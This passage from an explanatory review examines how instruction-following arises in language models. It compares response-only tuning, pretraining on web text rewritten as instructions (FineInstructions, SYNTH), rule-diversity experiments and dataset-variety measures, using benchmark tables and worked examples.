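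The term "non-instructional" can mislead here, because an instruction-tuned model wrote the continuations. After tuning on the original web texts instead, Mistral-7B scored 3.57, slightly below the untuned model. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern, scoring 3.88 untuned, 3.82 after tuning on the original texts and 5.12 after tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's continuations.

Actual instructions in the continuations do not seem to explain the gains. GPT-4o flagged only 0.7% of a sample as instructional, compared with 0.45% of the original texts. In a smaller experiment, filtering out instructional and conversational passages changed Mistral-7B's score only from 6.28 to 6.26. More likely, the model picked up the assistant's way of writing. Xie and colleagues say that experts would need to check whether the gains are genuine or the model is just imitating GPT-4's style.

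An and colleagues' version of this experiment has the same complication, because GPT-4o first rewrote the training text in the tone of a friendly assistant. After Llama-3.1-8B was tuned on 1,000 of these rewritten news excerpts, GPT-4's average rating of its responses rose from 2.12 to 3.24, compared with 3.70 after tuning on the LIMA responses. The poems in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment were not written by an assistant, but each came after a request for it. More of the same raw web text did not help in any of these experiments, which fits the idea that a model has to be shifted from web text in general to the kind in which people answer requests.

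### Whether this covers precise instructions

Most of the evidence consists of overall judgements of quality, which can be badly wrong about a specific property of a response. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned the base Llama-3-8B once on the LIMA data and once on 1,000 worked maths problems. On a test of school maths, the LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems and the maths version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24% of the time. On questions that required several facts, the same judge did favour the more accurate model. A judge that can overlook a wrong answer because of its presentation can also overlook a small failure to follow an instruction, such as a missing semicolon.

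The ranking test has a different weakness, which an invented example brings out. Take the instruction "Name three moons of Jupiter in alphabetical order, separated by semicolons", with these candidate responses:

| Response | What it gets right |
|---|---|
| Callisto; Europa; Ganymede | Everything |
| Callisto, Europa, Ganymede | Everything except the semicolons |
| Whisk the egg yolks with the sugar. | Nothing, since it answers another request |

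The test compares the fully correct list with the line about egg yolks. A model that responded only to the words "moons" and "Jupiter" would pass. The test never compares the two lists of moons, so a model could score 80.4% without any sensitivity to precise requirements. For the same reason, the equal scores of base and tuned models do not show that tuning leaves this sensitivity unchanged.

A better test would compare the probabilities of the two lists with and without the words "separated by semicolons" in the prompt, because commas are far more common in lists anyway. Suppose a base model makes the comma version 200 times as likely as the semicolon version without these words, and only 4 times as likely with them. The requirement has then changed the ratio by a factor of 50, but the model will still usually write commas. The model can therefore use the requirement, but too weakly for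 it to determine the response.

Response tuning should not help much in this case. Both lists look like an assistant's response, so tuning towards such responses makes both more likely and leaves the ratio at 4 to 1. More generally, if response tuning worked exactly as in the tiramisu example, the tuned model would meet only the requirements that the base model already favours meeting. To make it meet the others, training would have to reward obeying the requirement itself. This is only an argument, since Hewitt and colleagues did not run such a comparison, and real tuning surely changes more than one ratio.

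Their adapter gives a more concrete reason for doubt. According to a comment in the code, every response ended before 250 tokens, so the model would always have failed an instruction to write more than 400 words, a typical IFEval constraint. The penalty for repeated words would also make it harder to follow a request to use a keyword three times.

### Scores on individual requirements

An and colleagues came closest to testing precise instructions after response tuning. They used InFoBench, a benchmark that divides each of its 500 instructions into separate requirements and counts the share that a response meets. All the tuned models in this table used the Alpaca data:

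| Base model | Untuned | Responses only | Instructions and responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Training on responses alone produced 80% to 90% of the gain from training on complete pairs. This is much better evidence than a win rate, but some of the requirements are general ones about topic and suitability, which a model can meet without attending to detail.

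One of the instructions is to write five open-ended questions about thermodynamics for a high school exam. Each question should contain at least two keywords, which should also be listed in brackets after it, separated by a semicolon. The response-tuned Llama wrote questions about thermodynamics and put keywords in brackets, so it had clearly used some of the unusual details, but it put the brackets before the questions and separated the keywords with commas. The model tuned on pairs used semicolons and put the brackets at the end. Nothing in response tuning could have taught the model that this request called for bracketed keywords, so the tuning must have elicited some ability to follow precise instructions that the model already had. Tuning on pairs seems to help with details such as the semicolons and the position of the brackets.

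Xie and colleagues compared several versions of Llama-3-8B and found that light tuning looks less effective on IFEval. They also report scores on Arena Hard, which uses 500 difficult questions from real users and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each response with one from an older GPT-4.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Arena Hard win rate | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on 300,000 continuations of web texts | 33.3% | 36.0% |
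| Tuned on 300,000 synthetic conversations | 20.6% | 38.6% |
| The same, with preference training added | 32.4% | 41.2% |
| Meta's own Instruct version | 20.6% | 76.1% |

The version tuned on continuations beat Meta's by a wide margin with the judge, yet its IFEval accuracy was less than half that of Meta's version. The model tuned on conversations had plenty of instructions and scored only 2.6 points higher on IFEval, so missing instructions do not seem to explain most of the gap. Ordinary requests and replies evidently do not bring out, or teach, much of what IFEval measures. Meta's version went through a longer training programme, and the comparison does not isolate which part of it mattered. Xie and colleagues expect that closing the gap would take more extensive data and further training on preferences.

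The number of examples matters as well. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples or more and fitted the scores with a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where P is performance, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. IFEval scores followed this pattern less regularly than maths scores did, but they did not level off after a handful of examples. In the maths experiments, errors of format mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning continued to fall. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* attributes the advantage of full datasets over selected subsets on IFEval to their wider coverage.

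These results are evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough, but weaker evidence that tuning teaches new abilities. In the example of Jupiter's moons, a model that already takes the requirement into account a little would also need many examples before it reliably wrote semicolons, and its score would rise gradually as it saw them.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore measure how much information it takes to get a given performance out of a model. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with parameters θ, as

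$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Researchers can measure how much information a pretrained model still needs for a task by the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples, or a small set of additional parameters. If a few thousand bits are enough for a task that would otherwise need an enormous program, most of the necessary information must already be in the model. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so researchers search for short programs that work and treat their lengths as upper bounds.

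For school maths, the bound can be tiny. The base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%, and a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. On IFEval, the pretrained Olmo3-7B reached its best score of 68.5% with about 25 million bits (3 megabytes). That is five times what the same model needed for its best maths score, but still very little compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

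The researchers also applied their methods to a copy of Olmo3-7B with random parameters instead of pretrained ones. Its best IFEval score was 26.6%. A network that starts with no knowledge of language can apparently learn to satisfy about a quarter of the checks, which makes scores in the thirties less impressive. The 42-point gap between the two versions shows how much pretraining contributes, but it does not measure instruction following alone, because a model that cannot write sentences will also fail to write a given number of them.

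For SmolLM3, the smaller model, the best score the researchers got from the pretrained version was 49.6%, while its developers' fully post-trained version reached 70.5%. Post-training may have taught the model something new, or the search may have missed a program that would have brought out an ability it already had. Post-training also made good performance much easier to reach, since programs longer than about 10,000 bits then brought little further improvement. However, the developers of both models had included training data for IFEval in their post-training, which the researchers acknowledge could partly explain this.

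The programs for the pretrained models have a similar limitation, because their training data came from the same task as the test. The 68.5% therefore shows that a pretrained model can quickly learn to satisfy the kinds of constraint it is shown, but not how it would do on kinds it had never seen.

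## Pretraining on web text rewritten as instructions and answers

The tuning experiments show what a base model could do before tuning, but not which part of its pretraining text those abilities came from. This hardly mattered for models from 2019 or 2020, because people had written nearly all of that text for other people to read. Developers now pretrain on other material too, so an ability present after pretraining may not come from ordinary web text.

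### What a base model has read

Some developers add instruction data to the pretraining text. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on Alibaba's first Qwen models, cites earlier studies in which pretraining on instructions for many tasks improved results. It reports that the Qwen developers did the same, and that they removed examples that overlapped with the test questions behind their reported scores. This stops the model from memorising those questions, but the model is still trained on the same kinds of task. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same practice and gives better instruction following as one of its purposes. The Qwen2 developers also used existing Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text.

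Even a small share of instruction data in pretraining could matter. If it made up a hypothetical 0.1% of the 7 trillion tokens used to pretrain most Qwen2 models, that would be 7 billion tokens, or 14 million examples of 500 tokens each. Their later instruction tuning used a little over 500,000 examples.

Developers can collect instruction data by accident, because people post their conversations with chatbots online and researchers publish large collections of them. A crawler that copies these pages picks up instructions along with responses that follow them. *FineInstructions* draws on two such collections, with about 657,000 queries from WildChat and 559,000 from LMSYS Chat. Chatbot text may have an effect even without instructions, since Xie and colleagues' base models improved after tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's continuations of web pages.

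Part of the pretraining of the released Qwen2 base models was meant to make them follow instructions, so strictly speaking they are not base models. In practice, users can now infer from the label "base" at which stage the developer saved the model, but much less about what data it was trained on. If a recent base model answers a request well, this is poor evidence that models can learn to follow instructions from plain web text, unless somebody can inspect the pretraining data.

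A few open models are better evidence. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, a public collection of text from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. GPT-2 is even older. OLMo-7B is only partial evidence, because its pretraining text may include some chatbot transcripts even if nobody added them deliberately. The oldest models are weak at almost everything, so their failures are hard to interpret. A cleaner approach is to train new models from scratch, changing only the form of the text.

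### From web documents to instructions

*FineInstructions*, by Ajay Patel, Colin Raffel and Chris Callison-Burch, takes this approach. (This is a different Patel from the one with the 1,000-word essay.) The researchers turned web documents into pairs of instructions and answers, then pretrained models on nothing else. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They collected about 21.5 million queries from 20 sources, including forums, search engines and chatbot logs, and filtered out harmful ones and ones that overlapped with common benchmarks.
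2. A language model turned about 18 million queries into templates by replacing the specifics with labelled blanks. For each template it also described the kind of document that could fill the blanks and supply an answer.
3. A search model compared these descriptions with each web document and picked six suitable templates. It looked at five parts of the document separately as well as at the whole, so that the templates would not all draw on the same passage.
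4. Another language model filled in the blanks from the document and wrote an answer, mostly by copying. At least 80% of each answer had to come from the document.
5. A judge model rated every pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 4.

Llama-3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, produced the initial examples for steps 2 to 4. Smaller models trained on these examples did most of the work. The procedure produced 1.08 billion instructions from one collection of documents with about 300 billion tokens.

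One document in the paper is an exchange from a mailing list for people with insulin pumps. Spot writes that diabetes often comes with severe gum disease and a dry mouth, which lead to cavities and lost teeth. Jill replies that she knows all this, already flosses daily and has no time to floss after every meal. She signs off as still not flossing five times a day. An advertisement for Yahoo auctions and a notice about the mailing list follow.

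The search model matched this document with the template "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" Filling in the blank gave "what effects does diabetes have?" The answer opens with a few new words, "Diabetes has several effects, including being", and then copies Spot's sentence, including the misspelling "xerosomia". The writing model can give only the beginning and end of a long passage like this, and a program copies everything in between.

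A model trained on the original page has to predict Jill's refusal to take the advice, as well as the advertisement. After the rewriting, it has to predict an answer to a question. The fact about diabetes is the same in both versions and a person wrote it, but the question that goes with it is new. (The answer is also incomplete, since it covers only teeth.)

### The same number of tokens in a different form

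The researchers trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on the original documents and on several rewritten versions, using the same number of tokens for each version of a collection. None of the models was instruction-tuned. At test time, each prompt followed the format of the model's training text, and the models trained on original documents got the plain labels "Instruction:" and "Answer:".

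MixEval is a selection of questions from existing benchmarks. MT-Bench-101 consists of realistic requests, and a judge model scores the responses out of 10. The last column gives the share of AlpacaEval comparisons that the FineInstructions model won against the model in that row.

| Training text | Tokens | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 23 billion | 17.8% | 1.9 | 73.6% |
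| Documents with synthetic questions and answers | 23 billion | 19.8% | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| FineInstructions | 23 billion | 31.7% | 2.8 | – |
| Original documents | 300 billion | 24.0% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 300 billion | 22.8% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 300 billion | 27.1% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| FineInstructions | 300 billion | 33.0% | 3.9 | – |

The FineInstructions models did best on all three benchmarks. The question-and-answer format alone does not explain this, because with 300 billion tokens, the model trained on another method's synthetic questions and answers lost to FineInstructions more often than the model trained on the original documents did. The researchers suspect that the other methods produced questions and answers that imitated a narrow set of academic tasks. Many of their questions, such as "What club does Helen like?", also made sense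 only alongside the source document.

With 300 billion tokens, the rewriting seems to have helped the models use what they knew or read much more than it helped them recall facts. Among the parts of MixEval, the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, rose only from 20.4% to 20.9%. The score on DROP, a test of answering questions about a given passage, rose from 13.6% to 38.0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, it rose from 28.0% to 45.2%. With 23 billion tokens, however, the TriviaQA score rose from 3.2% to 13.2%, so the rewritten form may also make facts easier to learn when there is less text.

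The models trained on original documents are at least as relevant to the question of what web text can teach. On reading the responses, the researchers found that all of the models, including these, responded reasonably well and that few outputs were degenerate. With 300 billion tokens, the plain model won 36.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with the FineInstructions model. The gap on open-ended requests also narrowed as the models grew:

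| Parameters | MT-Bench-101, original documents | MT-Bench-101, FineInstructions | FineInstructions win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 2.8 | 3.2 | 65.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 3.5 | 3.9 | 63.6% |
| 7 billion | 4.4 | 4.3 | 59.0% |

This is what one would expect if the signal from web text is weak and larger models pick up more of it, though three model sizes are too few to show much of a trend. The MixEval gap did not close in the same way, and was still 9.6 points at 7 billion parameters. Also, the larger collection, Nemotron-CC, dates from 2024, so its "original" pages may already include some chatbot text.

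### A single stage of training on synthetic text

*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, replaces more of the original text. Its dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens of model-written text based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The researchers pretrained models on it and did no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards.

The researchers first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write examples for training smaller writing models. One of these models wrote queries about passages from the articles. To vary the queries, the researchers drew a random combination of properties for each, such as difficulty, kind of user and language. A second model received the query, the source passage and a related passage, and wrote an answer with reasoning. A fifth of the queries called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained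 only on confident answers would learn to always give one. The dataset also includes editing, arithmetic, multiple-choice and creative writing tasks.

To isolate the effect of the training data, the researchers trained three models with the same design and about 600 million parameters each, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. Without further training, neither the Wikipedia model nor the PDF model produced valid answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers then tuned these two models, but not the SYNTH model, on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions.

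| Pretraining text | Further tuning | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Yes | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | Yes | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | No | 42.2% | 24.3% |

The reasoning in SYNTH accounts for little of this advantage. A model trained on SYNTH with the reasoning removed still scored 41.8% and 22.0%.

The result before tuning seems to conflict with *FineInstructions*, where models trained on web documents did answer requests. Several differences could explain this. The FineInstructions models were three times as large and learned from a broad crawl, which would include forums and lists of questions, whereas Wikipedia articles contain almost no requests with replies. *FineInstructions* also used the ordinary words "Instruction:" and "Answer:" in its prompts, while *It's All Training* used a chat format with special markers that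 a model trained on Wikipedia would never have seen. The missing answers are therefore much stronger evidence about encyclopedic and educational text in an unfamiliar format than about the web as a whole.

The gap after tuning probably has little to do with following instructions. The tuned models scored about 25% on multiple choice, roughly what guessing among four options would give, and they should have scored lower if many of their answers had been invalid. A small amount of tuning had apparently taught them to give a letter, but not how to choose the right one. The comparison also favours SYNTH in some ways. Its text includes a great deal of multiple-choice practice and uses each selected passage 100 times in different forms, whereas the Wikipedia model was trained on the same articles about 17 times in the same form. Despite equal training, the SYNTH model also took more compute. It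 used 2,379 GPU-hours, including a share of those needed to generate the dataset, compared with about 945 for the Wikipedia model. Neither figure includes the calls to Gemini.

### Where the instruction following comes from

Both projects are good evidence that predicting text can produce a model that answers requests, if the text is full of answered requests. The prediction objective itself therefore does not seem to be the obstacle, which supports the earlier diagnosis of a wrong target. *It's All Training* describes behaviours such as following instructions as "written into SYNTH's pre-training corpus".

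Neither project shows that plain web text is enough, because the facts can come from web text while the link between instruction and answer comes from elsewhere. The SYNTH researchers traced the facts to the selected Wikipedia articles by testing a larger model trained on the same data. When they asked about subjects from those articles, the model declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of the checkable claims in its answers were correct. On other Wikipedia subjects, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of the checkable claims in its answers were correct. The model had learned to answer questions and when to decline, but the facts it could give depended heavily on the selected articles.

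The link between instructions and answers came partly from models already tuned to follow instructions. Gemini supplied it in SYNTH. In *FineInstructions*, people had written the original queries and most of the words in the answers, but Llama-3.3 70B Instruct and models that learned from it matched queries to documents and selected the passages that answered them. A skill that Meta had trained into Llama could therefore reach the new models through the data. This makes pretraining on the rewritten text closer to a very large round of instruction tuning than to a test of what the web teaches by itself. *FineInstructions* describes its objective as the one used in instruction tuning.

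Web documents can supply the information in an answer, but they are much less likely to show obedience to a precise instruction, because a document written before the instruction can meet an unusual requirement only by luck. Suppose the query about diabetes had also required an answer without commas. Spot's message contains one, inside a bracket, and the procedure had to take at least 80% of the answer from the page. It could have met the requirement by dropping the bracket, but a requirement to use only words of one syllable would have ruled out most of the message. So the copying rule helps to keep the answers factual, but it also limits how much the instruction can change their form. The mix of instructions also gives little practice in carrying out tasks, since only 6.42% are requests for something such as a critique and most of the rest are requests for information.

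SYNTH has more room for precise instructions because models write its answers from scratch. Its creative tasks include poems with a set layout and lipograms, which are texts that avoid a particular letter, but none of the reported benchmarks tests whether the trained models can write them. The 22 multiple-choice tests cover subjects such as medicine, finance and engineering, and the 8 open-ended tests cover facts, truthfulness and reasoning. The multiple-choice tests call for a particular form of answer, but a model can ignore an instruction to give only the letter and still get the mark, because the scoring program looks for a letter in several places and, as a last resort, accepts a capital letter standing on its own.

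The closest thing to a test of following precise instructions is tool calling, in which the model must request an outside program by name and supply the right values. The 600-million-parameter SYNTH model produced no tool calls until the researchers continued its training on a mixture that was 70% tool-calling data. Its score on a standard benchmark then rose from 28.0%, all of it earned on questions where the right response was to make no call, to 53.1%. Tool calls have a special format that nobody could guess, so this failure is weak evidence about how the model handles requests in ordinary words. But it does show that a model pretrained on tens of millions of instructions and answers still lacked a kind of response that was missing from its training text.

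*FineInstructions* uses a judge to score MixEval, MT-Bench-101 and AlpacaEval, and none of these benchmarks is designed to check requirements such as length or forbidden words. A more direct experiment would train one model on documents from before 2022 and another on rewritten versions of the same documents, give both the same small amount of tuning, and test them on IFEval and the paired test with contrary instructions. If the two models scored about the same, plain web text would have supplied most of what the rewriting adds for following precise instructions.

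## How many and how varied the instruction examples must be

Instruction tuning corrects the wrong target by training the model on examples in which the response nearly always carries out the instruction. But if a dataset has only a hundred different instructions, the model can fit it by memorising what each one calls for, without learning to follow new ones.

The first large experiments were encouraging. Google trained FLAN, the model in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, on about 60 datasets rewritten as instructions. When tested without worked examples on kinds of task absent from FLAN's training, it beat the larger GPT-3, also tested without examples, on 20 of 25 datasets. T0, from Sanh and colleagues' *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022), often beat models up to 16 times its size on tasks it had not trained on. InstructGPT's success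 against the much larger GPT-3 was also encouraging.

These results show that instruction tuning can carry over to new tasks, but they don't show how much variety the examples need, because the datasets differ in subject, wording, format and size at the same time. FLAN and T0 also used mostly standard tasks from language research, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which a model can do well without counting its words.

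### Replacing letters by rule

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, studied a task simple enough for them to count the instructions exactly. Each instruction is a rule x → y, which means "replace the first occurrence of x in the input with y".

Take the rule iss → art and the input "mississippi". The letters "iss" occur twice, starting at the second letter and at the fifth. Only the first occurrence changes, so the output is m + art + issippi, or "martissippi". If the rule is ssi → o instead, the same input becomes "miossippi". The input alone therefore says nothing about the right output, and a model that ignores the rule will fail. (The task is less of a toy than it looks. A list of such rules, applied over and over, can carry out any computation.)

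The researchers trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, so it had read no web text and had no existing ability for the training to bring out. Each training set had one million examples, split evenly among a different number of rules. The model saw each rule applied to 10,000 inputs when there were 100 rules, and to only 10 when there were 100,000. They then tested it on 100,000 examples whose rules had not appeared in training.

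Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised to new ones, however many examples there were of each. Accuracy jumped at around 400 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more always generalised, even with only a few examples per rule. For example, with one million training examples in total, a model generalised when they covered 100,000 rules (10 examples each) but not when they covered 200 (5,000 each).

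The successful models can't have succeeded by training on every possible rule, because the patterns in the main experiments were 20 letters long and there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of that length. A likely explanation is that memorising takes one entry for each rule ("when the rule begins with iss, write art"), while the general procedure of copying the second string over the first stays the same length however many rules there are. Memorising may therefore be easier to learn than the general procedure when there are 200 rules, but not when there are 1,000. The researchers offer no theory of why the jump comes where it does, which *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists as a limitation.

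In real datasets, some tasks are also far more common than others. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues kept the million examples but assigned most of them to a few rules. Models trained on 10,000 rules or more still performed well. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once the distribution was uneven enough, because more than half of the rules were so rare that the model was in effect learning from fewer than 500. A dataset can therefore be less varied than its number of instructions suggests if most of them rarely appear.

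### Copying the input

In those experiments the rule always applied. The researchers also tried a version in which x was sometimes missing from the input. When it was, the model had to return the input unchanged. For example, the rule iss → art leaves "canada" as it is.

Models trained on few rules learned to copy every input, whether or not the rule applied. Those trained on more than about 400 rules applied new rules correctly. It made little difference whether inapplicable rules accounted for 10% or 50% of the training examples.

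The researchers use a small calculation to explain why copying becomes the fallback even when it is the right response in only 10% of examples. Suppose there are 100,000 examples and 100 rules, and in 10% of the examples the rule does not apply. Copying is then right 10,000 times, while each rule applies in only 900 examples. This makes copying about 11 times as common as any other single behaviour.

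If the rule did not apply in half of the test examples, a model that always copied would score 50% without following the rule. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by scoring those examples separately from the ones where the rule applied. On IFEval, a model can also pass without following the instruction when its default answer already meets the requirement.

### Rules that all look alike

A large number of rules did not help when they were all of the same type. In a further experiment, the researchers restricted both strings in every rule to one of three patterns:

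- repeated letters, such as aaabbbccc
- a repeated block, such as abcabc
- a block that alternates with its mirror image, such as abccbaabc

In each case they trained models on rules with many repetitions and tested them on rules with fewer. A model that had seen only one of the patterns could apply new rules as repetitive as those in training, but the earlier version of the paper reports that its accuracy on less repetitive or unrestricted rules was always zero.

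It isn't hard to think of a shortcut that would have this effect. If every letter in every rule comes three times in a row, a model can read one letter in three and write it three times. That works for any number of new rules like aaabbb → cccddd and fails completely on ab → cd. (This is a guess, since the researchers did not look inside the models.)

Training on two of the patterns, repeated letters and repeated blocks, did not help either. Training on all three did help, and models trained on 5,000 rules reached high accuracy even on unrestricted rules, though models trained on 500 failed. So the jump at 400 rules is specific to one set-up. Models needed more rules when the rules were more alike.

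The inputs mattered too. In another experiment, the researchers varied how often the string to be replaced occurred in the training inputs, and tested every model on inputs in which the string occurred between 1 and 20 times.

| Occurrences in training inputs | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| Always 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
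| Always 15 | 0% | 0% | 59% | 84% |
| Always 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

With 1,000 rules, accuracy reached 94% when the inputs were varied, but only 41% when the string always occurred exactly once. Varied inputs could partly make up for a shortage of rules. Using 500 rules with varied inputs worked better than using 1,000 with most kinds of uniform input, but no kind of input worked with only 200 rules.

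### The same test on a pretrained model

All of these models were trained from scratch, whereas instruction tuning starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text. Most pretrained models can already replace one string with another, so the original task would not show what tuning had added. Zhang and colleagues made the task harder for Llama-2-7B by adding a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. For example, if the instruction is to replace "cat" with "dog" using a shift of 3, "The cat sat down" should become "The grj sat down".

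Llama-2 was tuned on 40,000 examples and tested on 5,000 with different words to replace. In 40% of the examples, the word to replace was missing, and the right response was to copy the sentence. When trained on few different instructions, Llama-2, like the small models, got the copying cases right and failed at the others. With more instructions, it learned to do both. The published text does not give the number of instructions at which this happened. The earlier version reports that with 9,000 instructions, removing half of the examples evenly did no harm, but removing them unevenly did.

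This complicates the idea that tuning only has to bring out abilities a model already has. Llama-2 presumably had some grasp of both replacement and letter shifting after pretraining, as the researchers assume, but it still needed many different examples to combine them as instructed. A few examples may be enough to elicit a behaviour as familiar as answering a question, but not one the model has rarely seen.

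*Only-IF* (2024), by the same three researchers, uses a task slightly closer to ordinary work. They gave Mistral-7B a rule of algebra, such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), and an expression containing something like (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)². The model had to match a to 2x + 5 and b to 3y − 6, then rewrite that part using the rule. With the training set fixed at 50,000 examples, including more rules again improved results on rules left out of training.

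### What counts as a different instruction

In the string task, anybody can count the rules. Natural language has no such count, as these invented instructions show:

1. Explain why the sky is blue in fewer than 30 words.
2. Explain how tides work in fewer than 30 words.
3. Explain why the sky is blue without using commas.

In the string task's terms, the word limit and the ban on commas are rules, and the sky and the tides are inputs. The first two instructions therefore share a rule. But if the second had a limit of 40 words, it is unclear whether that would be a new rule or the same rule with a different number.

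*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes three main ways to measure a dataset's variety, which are the distances between its examples, the number of clusters they form, and a language model's rating. Distances and clusters usually rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. An embedding would probably place the two instructions about the sky close together and the one about tides further away. A dataset with 10,000 topics could therefore score as very varied even if every instruction in it set the same word limit, which would be like having one rule with 10,000 inputs in the string task.

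The most thorough comparison of measures of variety is Yang, Nan and colleagues' *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025). They built 53 tuning datasets of 10,000 examples each, tuned Llama-3-8B on each one, and checked how well 11 existing measures predicted the results. Measures based on vocabulary did badly because even poor datasets used many different words. Measures that added up all the distances between examples could miss duplicates because the large distances outweighed the small ones.

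Their own measure, NovelSum, gives most weight to an example's nearest neighbours:

$$\text{NovelSum}(X)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha}\sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\,d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here d is the distance between the embeddings of two examples, and π is 1 for the nearest neighbour of example i, 2 for the next nearest, and so on. An exact duplicate is at distance zero, so it reduces an example's most heavily weighted term to zero. The factor σ is larger where the original data pool is crowded, so that two maths problems with similar wording can still count as different. The constants α and β set how strongly the adjustments for neighbour rank and crowding apply.

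NovelSum had a correlation of 0.97 with performance. That is impressive, although some of the datasets consisted largely of duplicates, and such extremes make a high correlation easier to reach. More importantly for precise instructions, performance here meant GPT-4's ratings on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so the result shows that variety in meaning is associated with answers that GPT-4 rates highly. The researchers did not count kinds of requirement or check whether the models met them.

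### Variety at a fixed size

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, kept the dataset's size constant and varied only its make-up. From a pool of 117,000 prompts, they drew sets of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 with more or less variety. They had one model rewrite all the responses to keep quality roughly even. They then tuned Llama-2-7B on each set and had a larger Llama model compare each tuned model's answers with those of a model tuned on a random set of 10,000. A score of 50 meant the two models were equal.

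They controlled variety by topic, by tag or by token. A tag describes one component of an instruction, such as its subject or intent, and a single instruction usually has several. These are the changes in score that their fitted lines imply between the least and the most varied set:

| What varied | 10,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of the instructions | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Tags of the instructions | +4.9 | +2.1 |
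| Tokens of the instructions | −5.5 | −1.8 |
| Tokens of the responses | +5.4 | +10.1 |

Tags are the closest to rules, and they had a larger effect than topics. But the gains were small, and forcing the instructions to use more varied tokens made the models worse. Varying the tokens in the responses had the largest effect. Li and colleagues think this is because the training loss covers only the responses. Length may also be a factor, since responses with many different words tend to be long, and judges of this kind tend to favour long answers.

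Ivison, Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025). They drew 10,000 random examples from a pool of 200,000 that came mostly from two sources. Llama-2-7B tuned on these examples scored 18.4% on AlpacaEval. When they instead drew equal numbers from every source, it scored 33.2%. But the average over seven benchmarks rose only from 40.9% to 42.2%, and the score on one reading test fell. Drawing equally probably helped on AlpacaEval partly because it included more examples that looked like AlpacaEval.

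None of these comparisons used IFEval, but *Only-IF* did. The researchers tuned Mistral-7B on a set of problems in maths, code and logic, and then on mixtures that replaced some of the problems with general instructions from Alpaca or from another collection, OpenOrca. These are the IFEval scores:

| Total examples | General examples in the mixtures | Maths, code and logic only | With Alpaca | With OpenOrca |
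|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 25.3% | 36.4% | 43.9% |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 24.0% | 37.1% | 46.3% |
| 60,000 | 20,000 | 22.0% | 31.9% | 46.7% |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 24.7% | 33.0% | 42.3% |

Using four times as many problems of the same kind did not raise the score. It stayed at about the level that Vergara-Browne and colleagues got from a network with random parameters, although their model and set-up were different. Replacing half of the 20,000 problems with OpenOrca examples raised the score by more than 18 points.

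This looks like the string experiment in natural language, and Zhang and colleagues present it as evidence for variety over quantity. But the mixtures differ from the problem sets in more than variety, because everyday requests are closer to IFEval's prompts than maths problems are. The gap between Alpaca and OpenOrca also suggests that variety isn't the only factor, since both are broad collections of general instructions. A test of variety alone would keep the topics and response style the same and change only the number of different requirements.

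Variety also has drawbacks. In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, a code model trained on 20,000 programming examples averaged 64.2% on four programming tests. Replacing 2,000 of the examples with Alpaca instructions raised the average to 67.2%, but replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5%. At some point the general examples replace programming practice that the model needs. These differences are only two or three points on small tests, so they are weak evidence for an exact best mixture.

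### A tenth of the data against all of it

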